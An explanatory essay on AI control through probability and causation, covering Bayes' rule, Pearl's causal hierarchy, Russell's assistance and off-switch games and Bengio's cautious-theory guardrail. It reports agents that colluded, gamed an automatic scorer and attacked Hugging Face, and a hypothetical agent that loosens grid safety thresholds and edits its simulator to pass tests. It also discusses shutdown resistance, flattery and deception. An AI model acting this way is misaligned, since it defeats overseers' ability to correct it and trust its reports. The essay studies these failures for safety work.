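# Probabilistic and causal reasoning as a route to the AI control problem

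## The control problem and the tools of probability and causation

The AI control problem is how to keep machines that are more capable than people acting as people want, and how to stop or correct them when they do not. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a stricter version in an essay for BBVA OpenMind, saying that systems of any degree of intelligence should "remain strictly under human control". Alan Turing raised the concern in 1951, when he told a Manchester audience that machines, once they could think, would probably take control at some stage. I. J. Good added in 1965 that a machine able to improve itself could leave human intelligence far behind.

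One family of answers to the control problem uses the mathematics of probability and causation. This mathematics was developed for other purposes, mostly diagnosis and data analysis, and readers need some explanation of it before they can judge whether it helps.

### Why a slightly wrong objective is dangerous

Most AI follows what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model. People define an objective, often as a number called utility or reward, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. A system that chooses actions for their expected effect on the world is called an agent. The standard model works well for chess or Go, where the rules fully define winning, but outside such games people leave things out of the objective.

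Omissions from a weak machine's objective rarely matter much, because the machine finds only the obvious plans, which are the ones its designers had in mind. A stronger machine searches more widely, and the highest-scoring plans it finds may well sacrifice something the objective left out. Some of these plans will also include steps to keep people from interfering, since a machine can't achieve its objective once it is switched off. None of this requires malice or consciousness. In Russell's account, a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly are enough for catastrophe.

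Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their designer has a true reward function over outcomes, and the agent maximises a proxy for it. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot running on a random, untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function over its camera images would do everything in its power to bring about whatever scenes score well, and those need not resemble the world people live in. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold somewhere between these two cases. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes ends up below the threshold, unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits of information about what is wanted.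 They attribute the risk to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", and limiting capability by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable.

The agent in the proof knows its environment and always finds the best policy, which no real system does. The theorem therefore describes a limiting case, without giving the probability that anyone will reach it. It does show that the result depends mainly on the assumption that the objective is fixed.

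A real case, though far from catastrophic, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

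### Prior, posterior and expected utility

An agent in the real world is hardly ever certain what state the world is in or what its actions will lead to. The usual recipe for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility: for each action, take the utility of every possible outcome, weight it by the outcome's probability, add up, and pick the action with the highest total. Antoine Arnauld proposed the averaging in the seventeenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in the eighteenth. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as though maximising expected utility. (One of the conditions is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.)

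The probabilities themselves change as data come in. The probability of a hypothesis before the data is its prior, the probability afterwards is its posterior, and Bayes' rule connects them:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Suppose a diagnostic program considers two explanations for fever in returning travellers, malaria and flu. One in ten of these travellers has malaria, so the prior probability of malaria is 10%. A blood test comes back positive for 90% of malaria patients and, wrongly, for 10% of flu patients. Out of 1,000 travellers, 90 of the 100 with malaria test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 with flu. Half of the positive results therefore come from malaria patients, so the posterior probability of malaria after a positive test is 50%.

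Suppose untreated malaria has a utility of −100, the drug's side effects have a utility of −20 for anyone who takes it, and flu without the drug has a utility of 0. Before the test, withholding the drug has an expected utility of 0.1 × −100 = −10, which is better than −20, so the program should wait. After a positive test, withholding it has an expected utility of −50, so the program should treat the patient.

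The result is only as good as two inputs that a person supplied, the values assigned to the outcomes and the list of hypotheses. If the person who wrote −20 forgot that some patients have a dangerous allergy to the drug, the program will recommend it to them anyway, which is a small example of the wrong-objective problem. The list of hypotheses can also be too short. A traveller with dengue fever has neither malaria nor flu, but Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the listed hypotheses, so the two posteriors will still add up to 100% however many tests the program runs. This is misspecification, in which neither the truth nor anything close to it is among the program's hypotheses.

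### How probability displaced rules

Before AI adopted these tools, the expert systems of the 1970s and early 1980s ran on if-then rules that programmers wrote after questioning doctors or other specialists. Nearly every rule had exceptions, so the programmers attached numbers to the rules and made up formulas for combining the numbers. Judea Pearl, the UCLA computer scientist who did most to replace this approach, recalls in The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner* that the formulas worked badly. He says that he and others later proved this was unavoidable, because uncertain rules do not combine the way logical statements do. For instance, if one infection causes two symptoms, a formula that scores them separately counts the same evidence twice.

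Probability theory handles such cases correctly, and Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that "probability is all that is needed" and that the field's many rival schemes for uncertainty were unnecessary. But a textbook treatment needs a table with an entry for every combination of events, which means more than a billion entries for just 30 yes-or-no variables.

Pearl's way out began with the observation that people cross streets and choose doctors without consulting any such table. Most facts have no bearing on most questions (his example is the colour of his uncle's eyes, which does not matter to a diagnosis). A Bayesian network puts this into a graph. Each variable is a node, arrows run into it from the variables it depends on directly, its "parents", and it carries a small table of its probabilities for each combination of their values. The probability of any complete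 state of affairs is then the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If none of the 30 variables has more than three parents, each needs at most eight numbers, so 240 numbers can replace a billion. Computing time can fall just as steeply when the graph is sparse. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl describes this as a change from exponential to polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows at a manageable rate instead of multiplying with every added variable. According to Russell, these networks were the main reason probability became the field's dominant tool for uncertainty, and engineers went on to use them for jet engines, Mars rovers and intensive-care wards.

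### From probability to cause

Pearl had been as sure as Cheeseman that probability was enough, but he came to think he had been wrong. The way experts drew their networks changed his mind. They always drew the arrows from cause to effect, such as from disease to fever, and they gave poor judgments when he asked for the reverse. Networks drawn in the causal direction also needed less revision when something changed. When a carmaker moves one part of the engine, the mechanic's causal diagram needs only one local correction. Probability cannot express the direction of causation. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle, and forcing the needle does not change the weather, but the correlation between air pressure and the needle is the same in both directions.

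Pearl's replacement is the structural causal model. The definition in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts:

- background variables, which factors outside the model determine;
- the variables of interest inside the model;
- a rule for each inside variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and the background variables;
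- a probability distribution over the background variables, which is where chance comes in.

The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves all the other rules unchanged.

With such a model, one can separate three levels of question, which Pearl (2018) arranges in a hierarchy in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Association, P(y | x), concerns what seeing one thing indicates about another, as when a symptom points to a disease. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns what would happen if somebody acted, as in "What if we ban cigarettes?" A counterfactual concerns what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl writes it P(yₓ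 | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

### One treatment at three levels

Half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of some disease and half a mild form. The doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 50% of the time with treatment and 40% without it; mild patients, 90% with and 80% without. The records for 1,000 patients look like this:

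| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

At the level of association, 58% of treated patients recover, against 72% of untreated ones. Someone who knows only whether a patient was treated should therefore predict a higher chance of recovery for an untreated patient. But withholding the treatment would be a mistake, because it helps both severe and mild patients. Treated patients recover less often only because doctors give the treatment mainly to people who are already worse off. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* discusses its relevance to tests for race and gender discrimination.

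To find the effect of intervening, strike out the doctors' rule and give everyone the treatment. The mix of patients is then the mix in the whole population, half and half:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

P(recovery | do(withhold)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

So the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. Both calculations average the same within-group recovery rates, but with different weights. The observational calculation weights the groups by their shares of treated patients, 80% severe and 20% mild, which gives the 58%. The interventional calculation weights them by their shares of all patients. When Z is the only common cause of X and Y, Pearl's general formula is P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

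The condition about Z assumes that severity is the only thing in this example that affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Pearl points out that no pattern in these records could confirm or refute that assumption. It has to come from knowledge of the hospital, or researchers have to run a randomised trial, in which a coin toss replaces the doctors' rule. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example where the common cause is missing from the data. Doctors reserve one of two treatments for older patients, and the records omit age. For one choice of numbers, nobody on that treatment recovers, compared with 37.5% of patients on the alternative. Yet 40% would recover if everyone got that treatment, and only 30% if everyone got the alternative.

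The error can also make a treatment look better than it is. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a drug that doctors prescribe mostly to patients it would help. Of the people who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of everyone else. But if the whole population took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did.

To calculate the expected utility of an action, a machine needs the probability of each outcome given that it *takes* that action. If it used the hospital's 58% and 72% instead, it would withhold a helpful treatment even though its arithmetic was correct.

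The third level is harder. Recovery rates, even from a perfect trial, do not settle whether treatment would have saved a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover. Suppose each severe patient has a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and recovers with treatment if u is below 0.5 and without it if u is below 0.4. This patient did not recover untreated, so u is at least 0.4, and treatment would have saved them only if u is also below 0.5. Six tenths of severe patients have u of at least 0.4, and one tenth have u between 0.4 and 0.5, so the probability that treatment would have saved this patient is one sixth, or about 17%.

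If one rule is changed so that an untreated severe patient recovers when u is *above* 0.6, recovery is still 40% without treatment and 50% with it, and all records and trials will come out the same. But this patient's u must now be 0.6 or less, and treatment would have saved anyone with u below 0.5, so the probability that it would have saved this patient is five sixths, or about 83%. Treatment harms no severe patient in the first model, while in the second it saves half of them and prevents another 40% from recovering. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so only knowledge of the mechanism can decide between the two models.

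The example is typical. Bareinboim and colleagues' Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that for almost every structural causal model, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels open. A model drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. The theorem covers inference from data alone, and people often answer higher-level questions by adding assumptions, as with severity above. Questions about whether a machine's action caused some harm usually belong to the third level, which concerns counterfactuals.

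### What today's systems contain

The strongest AI systems at the end of 2026 are trained neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers adjusted during training until the outputs score well. A language model produces a probability for each possible next word, but it has no explicit posterior (a list of hypotheses about the world with a probability for each) and no causal graph that an engineer could open and correct. Researchers disagree about whether training produces something equivalent inside the network. Pearl thinks that language models summarise causal knowledge people have already written down, by a process nobody has decoded. Russell predicted in 2022 that the field would probably return within a decade to modular systems founded on logic and probability, but so far it has not. Using probabilistic and causal tools for control therefore requires either building AI differently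 or getting trained networks to do the same job well enough.

Pearl himself is among those who doubt that machines of this kind would stay under control. There are four main proposals for addressing the control problem. Russell would make the machine unsure of its objective, so that it has a reason to let people switch it off. It would start with a prior over what people want and update it from their behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, would build a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals. One use would be to block other systems' actions when the probability of harm is too high. Tom Everitt and colleagues draw causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and its utility. Designers can use these graphs to see what an objective gives the agent an incentive to influence, and change the design. David Dalrymple and others would have people write and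 inspect an explicit model of the world, and let a machine act only after a check against that model shows the risk to be acceptably low.

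## Making the machine unsure of its goal

Russell's proposal starts from an objection to how AI defined intelligence. A person is intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and the field's founders applied the same definition to machines. Russell thinks this was the mistake, because although people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, they want machines to pursue human ones.

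A machine that pursues its stated objective will do what people want only if they can write down everything they want. Russell illustrates the difficulty with stories about genies, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. He also gives the everyday example of software that picks posts on social media, which is typically designed to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by making their tastes more predictable so that they are easier to please. Russell argues that software with this objective will learn the second method too, and that it may be adding to political polarisation.

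### Three principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from how people behave.

Russell presents the second principle as completing the field's turn to probability in the 1980s. Researchers accepted at that time that a machine would be uncertain about the world and the effects of its actions, but they kept treating its objective as certain, and Russell finds it hard to say why. A program that recommends medical treatments starts without a precise objective because patients, relatives, insurers and taxpayers all have preferences that are not known in advance. In the malaria example, the programmer entered −20 for the drug's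 side effects. Under Russell's proposal, that number would have a probability distribution too, which the program would update as patients reacted.

Uncertainty about the objective doesn't affect a machine's behaviour if the machine can never learn more about it. A program that assigns equal probability to side effects having a utility of −10 or −30 behaves exactly like one that is certain the utility is −20, because expected utility depends only on the average. The uncertainty changes the machine's behaviour once it can receive evidence about the objective while running. Russell considers this flow of information from people to machine the main difference between his model and the standard one.

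### How much a fixed objective would have to contain

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues also puts a lower limit on the information a designer would have to supply in advance to avoid catastrophe:

bits of information from the designer ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most achievable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far acceptable performance lies above what the agent would achieve by optimising a random objective, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome. The designer has to multiply D by 1/p because any particular safe outcome may be impossible, so the objective must in effect list many fallbacks.

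One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who had foreseen this could have ruled it out, but there are too many such loopholes to list. If an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, specifying one might take terabytes of data, and the list of fallback outcomes might run to millions or billions.

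Those figures are illustrations and depend on a strong assumption. The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, so the designer cannot teach by example. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, and it is an open question how much the bound would shrink if the theorem allowed for this regularity.

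Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might avert catastrophe by not fixing the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The designer could then correct the agent while watching it work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of or pick up evidence from its surroundings. This is close to Russell's proposal, but Marklund and colleagues have not proved that it would work.

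### The assistance game

Three years before Russell's book, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had given the idea a mathematical form. Russell was one of the four authors. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of:

- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for each player, a^H and a^R;
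- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) for the probability of the next state;
- a set of parameters θ, each describing one thing the human might want;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a prior over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, a state and a reward parameter θ are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ)].

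Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to program either behavior as a goal. The robot's best action depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ, so it can forget the rest of the history. This game is far easier to solve than most games in which two players hold different private information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed a further exponential factor from the computation and relaxed the requirement that the human act rationally.

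### Why the robot should not simply copy a person

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers which reward function would make a person's observed behaviour optimal. If a robot were given the reward function of someone who goes looking for coffee in the morning, it would go looking for coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is for the *person* to get coffee.

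This flaw is easy to repair, but the method also assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, which is often a bad way to teach. Someone who wants a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to every θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

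Say θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The person's efficient choice is two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes the person chose efficiently learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have concluded that they like both equally and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would give up 0.02 on their own choice and gain 4.1 from the robot's. With the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

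In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the robot again did better after demonstrations meant to teach than after expert ones. So designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that users act efficiently. But the best pair of strategies also requires the human and robot to coordinate in advance, and the paper concedes that nobody can program the human.

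### The off switch

A machine with almost any fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason.

The robot in their game has a plan whose value to the person is U. It does not know U, only a probability distribution over it. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait, and the person then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. A rational person who knows U lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The three options are therefore worth:

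- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

A software assistant could cancel all of somebody's meetings to free a day before a deadline. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to this being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −20 because one of the meetings matters a great deal. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which is more than 0, so an assistant that could not ask would cancel the meetings. If it asks first and the person refuses when cancelling would do harm, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected harm that the person prevents.

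If the assistant instead has a fixed objective that values cancelling the meetings at exactly +1, the average is the same as before, but the assistant has nothing to learn from the person. Waiting is worth 1 if the person is certain to agree and less if they might press the switch. Unless the person is perfectly rational, this assistant does better by its own objective if it bypasses them.

The unsure assistant waits because the person's decision carries information about U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of what acting is worth. Earlier researchers had tried to get the same result by adjusting the utility function instead. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, those attempts produced, at best, a robot that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

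### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person in the meetings example makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

This exceeds 1, the value of acting, when e is below about 0.46 (6/13), so the assistant should defer even to someone who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

The margin is this wide because the assistant is so unsure about the plan. If it were 99% sure the plan was good, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so it would stop deferring once the error rate passed about 2%. Sometimes a machine should not defer. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But critics object that a machine that keeps learning will eventually lose its uncertainty about everyone else too, and that human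 preferences are very hard to infer from behaviour.

A constant error rate is crude, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore uses a person who lets the plan go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, the person in the example approves the good plan 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 4.4. If the robot's distribution over U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

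Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises as U rises, so it measures how much the person's decision depends on the plan's real value. A correction occurs when the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. The robot waits if the first term outweighs the second, which happens when the robot is unsure enough and the person discerning enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that neither bell curves nor this pattern of errors is usually realistic. It solves the game for any distribution and any kind of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

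Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how a robot's uncertainty affects its usefulness in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of what the person wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. More uncertainty than that gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

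The game also omits much that matters for control. It consists of a single decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might do best to disable the switch, learn more about U, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. The paper acknowledges this and leaves repeated decisions and misspecification to later work.

### An assistant that builds houses

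For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with about ten possible goals at most and tasks such as collecting lemons. A robot needs an enormous amount of computation to choose well when it is uncertain about the goal, and it also needs a realistic model of how people will respond. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks.

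A person and an assistant build a house on a shared grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Some help, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

The team first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error. Early in training, the assistant lost a point for nearly every block it placed, because nearly all of them were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best tuned version built 7% of the house. To get that far, the team had to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, which they warn could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from building.

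AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates from the history of play which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then simulates sequences of moves and averages their reward over the houses the person might have in mind. The network's estimates replace an exact posterior over θ. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

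The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Models that assumed near-optimal play built much faster than real people and predicted their moves badly, and assistants trained with these models did worst. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation and search came closest to real people, finishing 75% of a house in ten minutes compared with their 80%.

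Using this better model of a person, the team compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained the way companies train language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, as a code-completion tool does. The other was trained further, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate an expert human assistant. Sixteen volunteers then built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated how helpful each assistant was.

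| Helper | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of house the helper built | Volunteers' rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The volunteers also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced ones by itself.

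This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure which of a vast number of goals is the right one. It is weaker evidence about control, because nobody in the experiment tried to switch the assistant off. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant never met a person with a kind of goal it had not prepared for. The comparison left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Companies use this method widely, but Laidlaw and colleagues found it hard to adapt to a game where many moves, such as a step to the left, mean little in isolation.

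### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to apply the method to a language model. Each chat message would count as an action, and θ would be a written description of a task that only the user's side can see. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since its reward would depend on completing the hidden task and not on the user's approval.

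In a related experiment with real language models, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained coding assistants to maximise the user's "empowerment", meaning the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. Simulated programmers' success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with a fine-tuned baseline. The team also ran a study with 18 people. Like Russell's proposal, the method aims for a machine that leaves important decisions to the user. But the training rewards empowerment directly, so the experiment does not test whether uncertainty about the user's goal produces deference.

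The sketch also depends on how well a language model can imitate a user. *AssistanceZero* had to solve this problem for Minecraft, and used recordings of real players. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies which found that language models imitate users poorly, because the users they play are too predictable, cooperative and well organised. An assistant trained on such users might misread people who don't always say clearly what they want.

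### Why Russell calls perfect alignment unattainable

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, published that October. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gave a fuller account of the interview in Ukrainian. In it, Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because it has led people to think the only solution is a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

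This follows from what Russell has argued for years. A machine that knew exactly what people want would still fit the standard model, with the right objective filled in. If the developers got that objective slightly wrong, the machine would be just as certain of it, and the off-switch game shows that a machine certain of its objective has no reason to defer to a person who might make a mistake. Russell's proposal requires a prior that includes what people actually want and a machine that keeps treating their reactions as evidence, so nobody has to get the objective right in advance. The 2016 paper on assistance games already ended by recommending that designers put no specific purpose into the machine.

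Russell also criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development. InternetUA reports that he would rather have governments require certification before a model goes on sale, as they do for airliners. The off-switch theorem could not yet support such a certificate, because it applies only to a machine with an explicit probability distribution over what people want, and language models lack one.

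## Building a predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio would begin with a machine that does not act, unlike Russell's, which acts on people's behalf while it learns what they want. Bengio's machine would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true, including statements about the harm an action might do. People or ordinary software would decide how to use the estimates. He calls it the Scientist AI because its only task is to explain data and make predictions from the explanations. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

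### How training instils goals that nobody chose

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and several similar incidents, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the agents' behaviour to the two stages of their training. In the first, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. The people who wrote it were pursuing goals, so a model that imitates their text also reproduces patterns of goal-seeking.

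The second stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network by trial and error so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Companies use it to train models to reason before they answer, complete tasks with software tools, and give answers that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague goal, and a model can gain it by flattering raters or hiding information from them. Bengio thinks this is why chatbots so often tell people what they want to hear.

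He explains self-preservation partly as Russell does, by its usefulness for almost any goal, and partly by imitation, since the wish to survive appears throughout human writing. Overlapping goals are enough to explain why agents cooperate, because they score better by communicating, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

Bengio says that words like "seek" are shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require models to be conscious. He presents his account as a set of hypotheses, which imply that misbehaviour will become more severe as models get better at finding high-scoring actions, unless developers change how they train models. The incidents are not enough to determine how much each stage of training contributes. A model that resists replacement may be imitating characters in stories, or it may have learned from reinforcement that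 staying in operation brings reward. Bengio's remedy would remove both causes, so it does not depend on how much each one contributes.

### Judging an action by a cautious theory

The remedy grew out of a different worry, which Bengio described in February 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Ordinary training settles on one explanation of the data when many others fit equally well. Observations alone rarely show what an action would do, so a network that has learned the wrong explanation may be confidently wrong about whether an action will kill people.

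He suggested that an AI should instead keep track of every plausible hypothesis. Its prior would favour simple ones, halving the probability for each extra bit needed to write the hypothesis down. The AI would reject an action if *any* plausible hypothesis predicted major harm. As long as the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the AI would therefore reject any action for which the correct hypothesis predicts major harm.

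Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned this into a rule with a proof. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the member who is right. Always following the most pessimistic member is safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a well-supported one. So their rule takes plausibility into account. For each theory, multiply its posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, and pick the theory with the largest product:

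cautious theory = the theory that maximises P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data)

The guardrail then looks only at the harm which that theory predicts, and blocks the action if it is above a set limit.

Say an AI agent that runs a city's waterworks proposes to save money by cutting the chlorine dose. The harm in question is an outbreak of illness, and the city will accept a risk of at most 1%. Three theories about the river fit the records so far:

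| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk of an outbreak | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bacteria only | 0.60 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| More bacteria after heavy rain | 0.35 | 0.2% | 0.0007 |
| A strain that only the full dose kills | 0.05 | 3% | 0.0015 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 0.28%, so a guardrail that used the average would let the agent cut the dose. Under the cautious rule, the guardrail uses the theory of the hardy strain, which has the largest product. That theory predicts a risk of 3%, so the guardrail blocks the cut.

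### What the proofs guarantee

The simplest guarantee is for independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same unchanging source. It also requires that the true theory be on the system's list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories on the list be identical. Bengio and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the cautious theory's predicted risk stays at or above the true risk after some number of observations.

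The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the largest posterior of all. From then on,

P(true | data) × risk(cautious) ≥ P(cautious | data) × risk(cautious) ≥ P(true | data) × risk(true)

The left inequality holds because no theory has a larger posterior than the true one. The right inequality holds because the cautious theory has the largest product of posterior and risk. Dividing both ends by P(true | data) gives risk(cautious) ≥ risk(true).

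The theorem does not give the number of observations required. Suppose the hardy strain is in the river, but the records so far give it a posterior of only 2%, with the heavy-rain theory at 38%. The products are 0.0006 for the strain and 0.00076 for heavy rain, so the rule selects the heavy-rain theory and allows an action whose actual risk is 3%. More data would eventually correct this, but the city has no way to tell whether it has enough.

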